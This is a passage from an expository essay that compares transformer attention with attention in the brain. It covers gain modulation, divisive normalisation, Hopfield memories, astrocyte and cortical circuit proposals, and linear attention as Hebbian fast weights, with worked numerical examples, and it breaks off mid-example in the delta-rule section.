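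Lindsay reports that neurons typically fire 20–30% faster when the animal attends to the part of the scene they respond to, with larger effects in later visual areas. The effect is much smaller before signals reach the cortex. *Spatial Attention Weakly Modulates Visual Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (2025) measured it in the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to the cortex. In one monkey, attention raised the average response from 25.2 to 26.1 spikes per second, less than 4%. *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex* recorded 474 neurons from two monkeys in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive these signals. Attention significantly affected only about 31% of the neurons in an average session, mostly within a second of the stimulus appearing.

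Animals can also attend to a feature, such as a colour or a direction of movement. According to the feature-similarity gain model, which Lindsay describes, attention to blue multiplies the responses of neurons that prefer blue by a factor above 1 and those of neurons that prefer very different colours by a factor below 1. It does so across the whole visual field.

Many neurons in V1 respond most to edges at a particular angle, and plotting the response against the angle gives a tuning curve. If attention multiplies the response, which is a form of gain modulation, the curve becomes taller but no wider. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* found that attention made the curves taller and had little effect on their average width. But it also raised the baseline, the part of the response that does not depend on the angle. Pure multiplication would raise the baseline and the peak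 by the same percentage, so any further rise in the baseline is additive.

Other studies have found effects that scaling a neuron's output cannot produce. *Optimal attentional modulation of a neural population* lists reports of narrower tuning curves, changes in synchrony between neurons, and neurons whose preferred location shifts towards the attended one. *Recurrent competition explains temporal effects of attention in MSTd* describes a dispute over whether attention is multiplicative at all, in which such shifts in the motion-sensitive area MT are cited as evidence against it. The shifts rule out a single gain factor on each MT neuron's output, which could not move the neuron's preferred location. Attention could still multiply signals at an earlier stage, because scaling a neuron's inputs could make it respond more to those from near the attended place and so shift its preferred location.

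### Divisive normalisation

Neurons also affect each other's gain. In divisive normalisation, a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to a larger group of neurons. Yang and Wang write it as

rᵢ = f(γIᵢ / (Σⱼ Iⱼ + σ))

Iᵢ is the input to neuron i, γ sets the overall scale, and σ is a constant that stops the response from growing too large when the total input is small. Synapses only have to add up the inputs, and feedback inhibition across the group can then do the division, at least approximately.

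Suppose two neurons each respond to a different object, with γ = 10, σ = 2 and f as the identity function. Attention to the first object multiplies the input to its neuron by 1.5.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention to object 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |

The first response rises by 25%, and the second falls by 17% although its input has not changed. If the first object were alone, the same attention would raise the response by only 12.5%, from 6.7 to 7.5. Normalisation thus makes the objects compete, and attention has a larger effect when both are present.

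Divisive normalisation is the closest biological counterpart of the softmax. If each input is the exponential of a score, γ is 1 and σ is 0, the formula is exactly the softmax. Neurons might approximate the exponential, as the locust's LGMD may do. If σ were positive, weak inputs would produce weak responses throughout, so attention would not need to put weight on the first token when nothing in the store is relevant.

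However, normalisation in the visual cortex operates across neurons that respond to the present scene, while a language model's softmax operates across records of earlier tokens.

How far biological attention depends on normalisation is also uncertain. Lindsay describes a common view that attention works by acting on the circuits that normalise responses. The V1 study gives this view mixed support. As the view predicts, neurons that attention affected strongly often also responded strongly to patterns surrounding the main stimulus, which are thought to act through normalisation. But 60–74% of the neurons were best described by a model in which attention multiplied or added to the response without contributing to normalisation.

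### The case for a close relationship

Yang and Wang argue that machine attention and biological attention are "very closely related". They treat both as dictionary lookups, and they assign the roles in spatial attention as follows.

| | Transformer | Spatial attention |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Computed from the current token | The attended location |
| Key | Computed from each stored token | The location each neuron prefers |
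| Value | Computed from each stored token | Each neuron's response before attention |
| Weight | Higher when query and key match | Higher when the two locations are close |
| Output | One average of all the values | A separate scaled response for each neuron |

The comparison works well for the product of weight and value, which is a change in gain, but less well for the product of query and key. A neuron's preferred location depends mainly on its wiring and hardly changes from moment to moment, so the brain can compute each score with fixed synaptic weights. In a transformer, the key depends on the token and the text before it, so computing the score requires multiplying two computed signals. Spatial attention therefore needs only the change in gain, which is also the kind of product neuroscientists have better evidence for.

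Unlike a transformer, the visual cortex also keeps the scaled responses separate, which preserves information about where things are. A later neuron that summed them would complete the transformer's calculation but lose that information.

Attention can also be much more selective in a transformer than in a single neuron. In the worked example, one value counts more than seven times as much as the other. A neuron that fires 25% faster under attention changes its influence by a factor of only 1.25, which a softmax would produce from a difference in scores of 0.22. Behaviour can be much more selective than this, as in Yang and Wang's example of inattentional blindness, in which people completely miss something obvious because they are attending to something else. Competition at later stages might turn modest changes in gain into nearly all-or-none selection, but that would take a series of small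 steps, while a transformer head can do it in one.

Medepalli and colleagues claim more broadly that the essence of attention in both brains and machines is multiplication. This is true of the equations, but the definition also covers LSTM gates, which they describe as a form of gain modulation. It is so broad that the brain could meet it without having anything like a transformer's queries, keys or store.

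### The case that they share little more than a name

Lindsay thinks attention in transformers is less like biological attention than earlier machine attention was. In the translation networks that first made attention popular, one recurrent network encoded the original sentence and another generated the translation. At each step, the attention weights depended on the state of the second network, so attention selected the parts of the original sentence needed for the next word. This resembles top-down attention, in which an animal's current goal determines what its sensory areas amplify.

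In a transformer, the queries come from the same text as the keys and values. Lindsay objects that this kind of attention leaves little role for recurrence, which the brain relies on, and has no obvious top-down signal. It creates a good representation of each word in its context instead of selecting information for a task. In some conditions, it does no more than a convolutional layer. Lindsay suggests that its closest analogue in psychology is priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital".

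The disagreement with Yang and Wang is smaller than it looks, because their example uses a query from outside the sensory neurons, as the translation networks do, and Lindsay also accepts a close match for such systems. Some image-captioning networks multiply the activity of all the units at one location by a weight that changes with each word of the caption. Lindsay compares this directly to biological spatial attention.

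Lindsay's objection about top-down signals applies less clearly to current language models. They feed each word they generate back in as input, so their output affects later queries. An instruction at the start of a text can also influence which tokens those queries match. Within a single step, though, signals pass through the layers in one direction. Lindsay's definition of attention points to another difference. The brain attends partly because it cannot process everything fully, whereas a standard transformer computes a key and a value for every token and compares them all before giving most of them a low weight.

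### Attention weights and gates

Yang and Wang also distinguish attention from gating. Attention weights are normalised, so one can rise only if others fall, but gates are independent and can all open or close together.

If the scores in the worked example rise from 2 and 0 to 5 and 3, the softmax weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Two sigmoid gates with the same scores would open from 0.88 and 0.50 to 0.99 and 0.95. Attention therefore usually has one focus or a few, whereas gates can also control the total amount of information that gets through. The output gate that Qiu and colleagues added to transformers provides this control.

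By this standard, biological attention is partly a gate. Where it acts through normalisation, strengthening one response weakens others, as in a softmax. The V1 neurons that are better described by simple multiplication or addition behave more like units with their own gates.

### A model of visual attention built from gates

In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how much of biological attention a network could reproduce with gates alone, without comparing queries and keys. Their model has two pathways. The feature pathway processes an image through convolutional layers loosely modelled on the areas of the visual cortex that recognise objects. The attention pathway runs in the opposite direction. At each level, it combines signals from the top of the network, information about the task and that level's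 features to produce a map of gating values.

The network processes its input several times in a row. On the first pass the maps are flat, and on each later pass the maps from the previous pass multiply the features:

X′ = X ⊙ (1 + 0.5a)

Here X stands for the features at one level and a is the map, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the gate can weaken a signal but cannot block it. This makes the gate more like the gain changes that physiologists record than like an LSTM gate.

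Salehi and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks with handwritten digits. The network named the right digit 99% of the time when moving patterns partly hid the digit, when a dot or an arrow indicated its position, when it was the odd one out among nine, and when it moved among distractors. In another task, the network had to name up to three digits one after another without returning to an earlier one, and it was right 95% of the time. Searching for a specified digit was harder, and the attention map marked 83% of the image correctly on a measure where chance is 50%. A larger network trained on photographs of animals named 87% of them correctly against moving backgrounds and 84% when a cue marked the target.

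They then trained smaller versions on tests from human psychology, with striped patches as stimuli. Each threshold in the table is the point where a fitted curve reaches 50%. A lower detection threshold means better performance.

| Test | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a faint patch (contrast) | Cue at the patch / elsewhere | 0.21 / 0.25 |
| Judge which of two patches has more contrast, when one is fixed at 0.10 | Cue at the variable patch / neutral / at the fixed patch | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.11 |
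| Detect a rotation among two patches | Correct cue / neutral / misleading | 8.2° / 8.8° / 10.1° |
| Detect a rotation, neutral cue | 0 / 1 / 3 / 7 distractors | 7.9° / 8.8° / 9.5° / 10.0° |

Attention changes human perception in the same directions. It makes faint patterns easier to detect and increases their apparent contrast, while distractors make changes harder to notice. Salehi and colleagues compare the effect of the misleading cue to inattentional blindness, which is a stretch because the threshold rose by only 15% from the neutral condition. They had also trained the network to detect exactly this kind of change, whereas people with inattentional blindness miss things they do not expect. Because the training taught the attention maps to mark the cue, some benefit at the cued location is unsurprising.

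The network's units also behaved like neurons in some respects. In one test, a cue marked the start of one of two curves, and the network had to follow that curve. The same curve could be the target on one trial and the distractor on another. Units in the first layer responded more when their curve was the target. Their median modulation index, which is the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, was 0.43, so the response to the target was about 2.5 times as large as the response to the distractor. The index was 0.27 for neurons in macaque V1 during a similar task, but the macaque study defined it slightly differently, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

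In a late layer, attention made tuning curves taller without changing their width or preferred angle, as earlier experiments had found in visual area V4. This match is weak evidence for the model because it was designed to multiply, although the later layers and normalisation could have distorted the result. Salehi and colleagues also included only units with bell-shaped tuning curves.

A more informative test examined how the network separates objects from backgrounds. It used a coloured shape on a blank background and a blank shape on a coloured background, arranged so that a unit with a limited view received the same local image from both. Units in the feature pathway responded to the local image. Units in the attention pathway responded according to which side the object was on, much like the border-ownership neurons of the visual cortex. The network had been trained only to classify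 shapes, colours and textures, with no explicit guidance on where to attend.

The model is less biological in how it learns. Salehi and colleagues trained it with backpropagation through time, reused the same weights across the image, and for some tasks supplied masks marking each object's exact outline. They approximated divisive normalisation with layer normalisation, but Yang and Wang point out that such methods subtract the mean input and divide by the standard deviation, which neurons may be unable to compute.

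In the model, gates with a limited range, controlled by feedback, are enough to produce many of the effects of visual attention without a growing store, a comparison of every pair of items or a softmax over past inputs. Those features let a transformer retrieve a single item from among thousands, which the model cannot do. The digit network's working memory is a recurrent layer of fixed size, which is enough to keep track of three digits.

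## Neural circuits proposed for transformer attention

Several research groups have designed neural circuits that could carry out attention much as a transformer does. Their designs differ most in how they represent the keys. If neurons carry the keys as activity, the circuit has to multiply two computed signals to get each attention score. If the keys are synaptic strengths, an ordinary weighted sum gives the same score, but the brain has to set new synaptic strengths for every token.

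### Cortex and thalamus

Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, represent the keys as activity. In their circuit, the thalamus sends signals about every token to the cortex, where two kinds of pyramidal cell perform the multiplications. Each cell in layers 2 and 3 receives one entry of the query near its cell body and one entry of the key on its apical dendrites, and its firing rate represents their product. These cells excite the apical dendrites of nearby layer 5 cells, where the products add up to the score. Each layer 5 cell also receives one entry of the value on its lower dendrites and multiplies it by the score.

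Suppose the query is (3, 1), the key is (1, 2) and the value is (2, 4). The two upper-layer cells multiply the matching entries of the query and key, so they fire at 3 and 2, and the score is their sum, 5. The two layer 5 cells multiply the value by this score and fire at 10 and 20. A second group of layer 5 cells adds up the results for all the tokens and sends the total to another part of the thalamus. Each cortical area computes one attention head, and the thalamus combines the outputs of several areas.

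The basic unit of this circuit is a microcolumn, a narrow vertical group of about 100 neurons. Each query-key pair needs its own microcolumn, so n tokens need n² of them. Granier and Senn arrange these in n larger columns. All the microcolumns in a larger column receive the same query, but each receives a different key and value.

They compare these numbers with the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch signals from the whiskers. It has 33 larger columns, called barrels, each about 200 micrometres across. About 33 microcolumns with a diameter of 30 micrometres would fit into one barrel, so both counts match n = 33. Such an area has roughly 100,000 neurons and the whole mouse cortex has about 10 million, so the cortex would have room for about 100 heads.

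The agreement between the two counts is weak evidence, because the number of microcolumns that fit is inversely proportional to the square of their assumed width. By the same calculation, a barrel would hold about 48 microcolumns if each were 25 micrometres wide, or about 19 if each were 40 micrometres wide. Neuroscientists still debate the status of cortical columns, as *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* acknowledges.

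Thirty-three tokens is about one sentence of English. GPT-3 could handle 2,048, and models that accept a million have been available since 2024. At 2,048 tokens, one head would need 4.2 million microcolumns, or about 420 million neurons. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, enough for 38 such heads, but GPT-3 has 9,216. At a million tokens, a single head would need more than a thousand times as many neurons as the human brain contains. Leaving out comparisons with later tokens, as language models do, would only halve the number of neurons needed.

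The circuit suits whisker signals better than language. Each barrel mainly handles one whisker, so the tokens would be signals that reach the cortex together. Words arrive one after another, so the brain has to hold the earlier ones while the circuit compares them with the latest. Granier and Senn suggest that waves of activity travelling through the thalamus could hold the recent past and the hippocampus the more distant past, but they do not work out either mechanism.

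They also replace the softmax, which they consider hard to implement with neurons. In their circuit, the score first appears inside the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, and a softmax would have to pool these dendritic signals across a whole column. Instead, they use a form of linear attention. A function φ makes every entry of the query and key positive, and inhibitory neurons divide the result by the total activity of the upper-layer cells in the larger column:

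weight = φ(k) · φ(q) / Z

Here Z is that total. This is a form of divisive normalisation, which physiologists have recorded in the upper layers. It also avoids the problem that firing rates cannot be negative, at least for queries and keys. But it can be much less selective than the softmax. For two tokens with scores of 5 and 3, dividing by the total gives weights of 62.5% and 37.5%, whereas the softmax gives 88% and 12%.

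The evidence for the circuit is mostly anatomical. The thalamus sends the cortex two kinds of projection. One is dense and focused, and ends mainly in layer 4 and lower layer 3. The other is diffuse, and ends mainly in layer 1 and upper layer 5. This suits the design, because each query has to reach only one larger column, while every key and value has to reach all of them. The connections between the two groups of layer 5 cells also run mainly in the direction the design requires. But Granier and Senn already knew of these findings when they assigned the roles, so the findings are not an independent test of the circuit.

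The best physiological evidence concerns the second multiplication. In 2018, Michael Quiquempoix and colleagues used light to silence upper-layer pyramidal cells and found that these cells control the gain of layer 5 cells. In 2004 experiments that Senn worked on, input to the apical dendrites raised the gain of layer 5 cells. However, those cells also responded to input at the cell body alone, whereas a true product would be zero whenever the score is zero.

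This difference matters when there are many tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 1 and a value of 10, and 32 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0 and a value of 5. Exact multiplication gives a total of 10. If each cell instead responds with its value times (1 + score), the total is 180, and inhibition would have to subtract a baseline of 170 to recover the right answer.

Granier and Senn write that they "do not claim that the brain implements transformers per se". Their circuit covers only the attention step, not the feed-forward layers that follow it, and they leave open how its synapses would learn.

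### Attention as an associative memory

Storing the keys in synapses connects attention to a much older model of memory, John Hopfield's 1982 network. Its neurons are either on or off, and all are connected to one another. Each memory is a pattern of activity, and storing it strengthens the connections between neurons that have the same state in that pattern. When the network starts from part of a memory, its neurons update repeatedly until they settle into the whole pattern.

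Such a network can store only about 0.14 memories per neuron. Krotov and Hopfield (2020) calculate in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* that a network with one neuron for each pixel of a 64 × 64 image could store about 573 images. That is far fewer than the 3,000 to 5,000 written characters that a well-educated Japanese reader recognises.

In the 1982 network, each memory pulls on the current state in proportion to their overlap, which is the dot product of the two patterns. Similar memories therefore interfere with one another. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed that the network can store far more memories if the pull grows more steeply with overlap. If two memories have overlaps of 10 and 8 with the current state, the first pulls 1.25 times as hard as the second in the original network, about twice as hard if the pull is proportional to the cube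 of the overlap, and about seven times as hard if it is exponential.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to neurons with graded activity. Their network updates its state s by the rule

new s = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where α = softmax(β xᵢ · s)

The x's are the stored memories, and β is a constant that sets how heavily the best match is weighted. This update is transformer attention, with the state as the query and each memory as both key and value. Suppose the memories are (2, 0) and (0, 2), β is 1, and the network starts at (1, 0). The softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first update gives (1.76, 0.24). The second gives (1.91, 0.09), and the network settles near (1.96, 0.04), which is almost the first memory.

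A transformer head performs only one such update. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one is usually enough when the memories are well separated. They also found that many heads average over tokens instead of retrieving single items. Heads in the first layers mostly average over all the tokens, and those in higher layers average over smaller groups.

The equivalence is exact only for this retrieval step. A Hopfield network completes a pattern, so its output is the same kind of thing it stores, whereas a transformer returns a value that can differ completely from the key. To include values, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the retrieved pattern by another matrix. A transformer uses a single independent matrix in place of the resulting matrix product.

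### Removing the many-neuron synapse

Attention's equivalence to a Hopfield network does not make it biologically plausible, because the steeper functions seem to require connections that join more than two neurons. Suppose the pull of each memory depends on the square of its overlap. The overlap is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, so squaring it produces terms that multiply the activities of two neurons. If connections between the neurons have to compute these products directly, each connection must join three neurons, two sending and one receiving. Higher powers multiply the activities of more neurons, and an exponential includes products of every size. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) describes such a connection as unlike any conventional biological synapse.

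Krotov and Hopfield solve this problem by adding one hidden neuron for each memory. The synapses onto a hidden neuron have strengths equal to the entries of its memory, so the neuron's weighted sum is the overlap. The neuron then applies the steep function to the overlap and sends the result back through synapses with the same strengths. Every synapse joins only two neurons, and the many-neuron terms appear only if one removes the hidden neurons from the equations.

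This design also removes most of the multiplication from attention. The keys are stored as synaptic strengths, so comparing them with a query takes only weighted sums. For the longest text GPT-3 can process, 2,048 hidden neurons with 128 input synapses each would replace the 262,000 multiplications that a head needs to compare the last token's query with every key. If the hidden neurons' output synapses store the values, the final average is also a weighted sum. Only the softmax then needs another kind of operation, which shared inhibition might provide.

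The drawback is that the network can never store more memories than it has hidden neurons. The mathematical results that give huge capacities assume an unlimited number of these neurons. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* makes the related point that a network can have an exponential number of stable states without being able to store that many arbitrary memories in its connections.

Krotov and Hopfield use a narrow definition of biological plausibility, the absence of synapses that join many neurons. They acknowledge that real neurons are unlikely to have equally strong synapses in both directions. Their proof that the network settles requires this symmetry, but a single step of attention doesn't, because its keys and values can differ.

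A more serious difficulty is writing a new key and value for every token without disturbing the old ones. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a possible solution by Danil Tyulmankov and colleagues. Each hidden neuron is a slot, and only the slot that has gone unused for longest can change. A chemical signal that reaches the whole network, perhaps acetylcholine or dopamine, determines when the network overwrites that slot with a new memory. Even if this works, synapses may not change fast enough to do it for every word.

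### The hippocampus

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is an obvious place to look for such a memory, because damage to it impairs memory for events and places. It receives most of its input from the cortex through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) modified a transformer to learn about space. The model moved around a grid with an object at each position and had to predict the next object. For example, after one step each north, east, south and west, it was back at the start and had to predict the first object again, even if it had never made that last step before. The query represented the current position, the keys represented earlier positions, and the values represented the objects there. Attention therefore retrieved the object from the model's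 last visit to the same position.

The network had to learn its own code for position, which it updated after each movement using weights specific to that movement. After training in many environments, some units in this code were active at regularly spaced positions, much like grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. Others were active in stripes, like another type of entorhinal cell.

Recurrent networks without attention can also develop grid-like units, and here the units appeared in the recurrent position code, so Whittington and colleagues are right not to rest their case on this resemblance. Their main argument is that an earlier model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, retrieves memories with nearly the same formula as attention. That model stores combinations of position and object in its synapses. When it receives a position, it returns a sum of stored objects weighted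 by how well their positions match it.

The match requires taking only one step of a retrieval process that normally repeats, ignoring a nonlinear function, and treating some extra weighting factors as constant. The older model also lacks the transformer version's softmax. The transformer version learned from less data and could store more memories, although Whittington and colleagues say the comparison was not fair because they had not optimised the older model for speed. The result connects a transformer to a model of the hippocampus, so its relevance to the brain depends on how well that model describes the hippocampus.

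Gershman and colleagues propose instead that the hippocampus and nearby areas store keys, while the rest of the cortex stores values. They compare the keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a page without including the page's contents. Storing the two separately would let the brain make keys as distinct as possible, to tell memories apart, while the values preserve detail. This could explain why people often fail to recall something and then remember it later with a better cue. But they describe the biological implementation as an open question.

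Different proposals give the hippocampus different jobs. CA3 and CA1 in the table are two of its regions.

| Proposal | Role of the hippocampus |
|---|---|
| Krotov and Hopfield | Some CA3 cells represent features and others are hidden neurons, or CA1 cells are the hidden neurons |
| Whittington and colleagues | Cells store combinations of position and object, which serve as both keys and values |
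| Gershman and colleagues | Stores the keys, while the cortex stores the values |
| Granier and Senn | CA3 compares two inputs to compute attention weights, and CA1 applies them to a third input |

The known anatomy is compatible with all of these proposals, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Krotov and Hopfield add that the hippocampus does much besides retrieving memories, such as imagining the future, which makes it hard to tell which connections serve memory. Cell numbers set a looser limit. Human CA3 has about 2.3 million pyramidal cells, so with one hidden neuron per memory it could store at most 2.3 million memories. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares only the functions of transformers and the hippocampus, and explicitly does not claim that they are anatomically alike.

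### Astrocytes as the normaliser

Leo Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that astrocytes could do the normalising that attention requires. Astrocytes are non-neuronal cells that wrap around synapses and signal mainly through changes in their calcium level. They detect the transmitter a synapse releases and respond with chemicals that strengthen or weaken that synapse. A single human astrocyte can cover 270,000 to 2 million synapses.

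Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, propose a circuit in which an astrocyte surrounds the synapses between a hidden layer of neurons and an output layer. The circuit alternates between two phases. In the writing phase, a token's key activates the hidden neurons and its value activates the output neurons. Synapses between active neurons grow stronger, and the astrocyte becomes more sensitive to each hidden neuron in proportion to that neuron's activity. In the reading phase, a query activates the hidden neurons, and the astrocyte divides the strength of all the synapses by its calcium level.

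Suppose there are two tokens, two hidden neurons and one output neuron.

| | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from token 1 (value 10) | 2 | 1 |
| Activity from token 2 (value 40) | 1 | 3 |
| Synaptic strength after writing | 2×10 + 1×40 = 60 | 1×10 + 3×40 = 130 |
| Astrocyte's sensitivity after writing | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

If a query activates only the first hidden neuron, at a level of 1, the synapses deliver 60 and the astrocyte's calcium level is 3, so the output is 60/3 = 20. This is the average of 10 and 40, weighted 2/3 and 1/3 according to how well each token matches the query. The astrocyte doesn't need to compare individual tokens because its sensitivities keep a running total of the keys.

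The circuit described so far computes linear attention. To approximate the softmax, it needs hidden neurons whose activities for a key and a query have a dot product close to exp(k · q). Random weights followed by an exponential or a cosine can achieve this if there are enough hidden neurons. Kozachkov and colleagues found that the circuit came very close to a transformer with five to ten times as many hidden neurons as numbers in each token's representation. They also copied weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model, and gave the circuit 200 words of text. With enough hidden neurons, the simulated calcium levels closely followed the totals that ALBERT's softmax divides by. These tests confirm the mathematics but used no biological data.

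Inhibitory neurons could replace the astrocyte by using shunting inhibition, but Kozachkov and colleagues doubt this, because it is disputed whether shunting really divides. For astrocytes, they can cite an experiment on the hypothalamus in which these cells scaled the excitatory synapses around them by a common factor. This is the right kind of operation, but the experiment does not show that the factor depends on a total of stored keys.

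Timing is the proposal's main weakness. Astrocytes take a few hundred milliseconds to respond to neurons. If each of 12 successive transformer blocks took 300 milliseconds, processing a word would take 3.6 seconds, but people usually speak two or three words per second. The writing phase also requires the astrocyte's sensitivity to change with every token. When the proposal appeared, experimenters had not observed such changes in under a second, possibly because calcium recordings were too slow to detect them. To work like a language model, the circuit would also have to switch between writing and reading for every word.

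Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing the idea by training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task, then silencing astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If hippocampal activity still resembled the transformer's as closely as before, that would count against the hypothesis. A weaker resemblance would be harder to interpret, because astrocytes also regulate blood flow and clear away debris, so silencing them could disturb neurons in many ways. A more specific test would measure the synapses' response to a fixed input as the animal stores more items. If astrocytes divide that response by a total that grows with each item, the synapses should weaken together.

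A second proposal gives astrocytes a larger role. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, suggest that calcium moving between an astrocyte's branches lets activity at one synapse affect another. Two synapses involve four neurons, so by linking them the astrocyte in effect provides the many-neuron synapse that Krotov and Hopfield had worked to avoid. The model stores memories in how easily calcium passes between each pair of branches.

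A network of N neurons could then store on the order of N³ memories without a hidden neuron for each. But to reach that capacity, every branch must exchange calcium with every other, at a specific rate for each pair. A network of 1,000 neurons would have a million branches, each with a million adjustable links. Without such links, the capacity falls to around N. It is not known how many of these links a real astrocyte has.

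The second proposal predicts that blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes would impair recall. That result would not distinguish it from the first proposal, in which the branches also have to share calcium so that they all divide by the same number.

### Pyramidal columns in language areas

In *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (November 2026), Garavaglia and Giunti look for attention in the back part of the temporal lobe, which helps people understand language and includes the region traditionally called Wernicke's area. They build on their earlier distinction between an output that becomes another component's input and one that sets another component's weight. In an attention head, keys set the weights that act on the query, and values set the weights that act on the normalised scores.

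The proposal uses a different mechanism for each step. Excitatory neurons carry the query, and inhibitory neurons that carry the keys form synapses on the ends of the query neurons' axons, where they reduce the release of transmitter. This kind of inhibition is well documented, but it can only weaken a signal, so a stronger key would lower the score. For a larger key to raise the score, the inhibitory neurons would have to fire less, which the proposal does not explain.

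The mechanism for values is more speculative. Neurons that carry a value excite a dendrite, which promotes the growth of a nearby spine, a small outgrowth that can receive a synapse. The neurons that carry the scores then connect to the new spine, so the value determines how strongly a score gets through. Experiments have shown that glutamate can trigger the growth of spines that soon become functional. But this circuit would need synapses to form and change as quickly as people hear words, and Garavaglia and Giunti leave open whether they can.

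The proposal also has no circuit for the softmax. It allows the brain to use some other operation in place of exact multiplication, which makes the idea easier to reconcile with biology but harder to test. It also leaves open the empirical question of whether the language areas have the required organisation.

They do make one prediction that anatomists could check. If the temporal areas contain the attention heads of every layer and the frontal language areas do everything else, signals must pass back and forth between them. With N layers, the heads send output forward N times but receive results back only N − 1 times, because the last layer's output goes elsewhere. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the two regions, might therefore have more fibres running forward than back.

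In a standard transformer, each crossing uses the same number of channels in both directions, so the predicted ratio of forward to backward fibres is N to N − 1, where N is the number of layers. With 12 layers there would be 9% more forward fibres, and with GPT-3's 96 layers only 1% more. Such a small difference would be hard to measure, and other routes also connect the two regions. A larger imbalance could easily have another cause, so finding one would be weak evidence that these areas contain attention heads.

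### What a workable design can prove

These designs weaken the argument that a brain could not use transformer attention because no group of cells could compute it. They weaken it only to the extent that their assumptions hold, and each assumes something biologists have not established, such as exact multiplication in dendrites or very fast changes in astrocytes. Even a design without unproven assumptions would show only that a brain could use this kind of attention, not that it does. Kozachkov and colleagues themselves expect that there may be many biological ways to build a transformer.

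Researchers have tested some of the components with recordings. Besides the work on upper-layer cells and on astrocytes in the hypothalamus, Granier and Senn cite a 2023 experiment in which suppressing feedback to the visual cortex eliminated the effect of attention on neural responses. But all these findings concern gain control, not the comparison of queries with keys.

A more decisive experiment would vary the query and the key separately. In the circuit for the cortex and thalamus, changing the query should change which microcolumns are most active without changing the values they carry. Doubling the match between one key and the query should affect layer 5 cells in proportion to the values they carry. If attention only added excitation, the effect would be the same whatever the value. In a circuit with keys in its synapses, the same query should produce a different response as soon as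 the animal has stored a new item, even if the rest of the input is the same.

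## Attention as rapid change in synaptic strength

Storing keys in synapses removes most of the multiplication from attention, but in Krotov and Hopfield's network each memory needs its own hidden neuron. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can instead store all the tokens in one shared set of synapses, which each new token changes a little.

### From a product of activities to a change in a synapse

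Without the softmax, each token contributes its value multiplied by its score, and the output is the sum:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

The query q is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

y = (Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ)q = Wq

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table that multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another. W is the running total of these tables, and each new token adds one more:

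new W = W + v ⊗ k

Suppose one token has the key (1, 2) and the value 3, and another has the key (2, 0) and the value 5. For the query (1, 1), the scores are 3 and 2, so the output is 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 19. The second route gets the same output without computing any scores. It adds 3 × (1, 2) to 5 × (2, 0) to get the weights W = (13, 6), then applies them to the query, which gives 13 + 6 = 19. This shortcut doesn't work with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score, because the query can then no longer be factored out of the sum.

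In a brain, W could be the strengths of the synapses from neurons that carry the key to neurons that carry the value, as in Kozachkov and colleagues' astrocyte circuit. When a token arrives, the synapse from neuron i to neuron j changes in strength by vⱼkᵢ, the product of the two neurons' activities, which is a Hebbian update. When a query arrives later, the receiving neurons only need to compute ordinary weighted sums.

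No other multiplicative interaction is as easy to explain biologically. Both factors are already at the synapse, so the cell does not have to scale one incoming signal by another, and no third neuron has to reach the synapse. Baldi and Vershynin point out that adding a signal to a weight produces a product, which is what happens here when the circuit adds to a synapse's strength and that strength then multiplies the next input. With keys and values of 128 entries, the circuit needs only 256 neurons and 16,384 synapses, however long the text is. A softmax head of that size has to store 524,288 numbers for a text of 2,048 tokens.

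Teuvo Kohonen described a memory of this form in 1972, long before the transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems in which one network learns to change the weights of another as the input comes in. The changing weights are called fast weights, and those that stay fixed after training are called slow weights. In linear attention, the slow weights are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Irie and Gershman conclude from the equivalence that a transformer without the softmax gains nothing from its growing store, because a network with a W of fixed size computes exactly the same outputs.

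### The delta rule

Adding a new table for every token makes queries return the wrong value when a key repeats. In an example from Irie and Gershman, keys have three entries and values have two. Storing a value under the key (0, 1, 0) changes only the two synapses from the second sending neuron. If the value is (4, 7), their strengths become 4 and 7, and the query (0, 1, 0) returns (4, 7). If the same token arrives again, the strengths grow to 8 and 14, and the query returns twice the right value.

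The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960 for training simple networks, prevents this. It compares the new value with what the synapses already return for the key, and stores only the difference:

new W = W + η(v − Wk) ⊗ k

Here η is a learning rate that the network computes separately for each token. When η is 1, the second presentation changes nothing because v − Wk is zero. If the key appears again with the new value (6, 7), the rule adds (2, 0), so the new value replaces the old one.

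Similar keys still interfere. Suppose the network has one receiving neuron and stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8).

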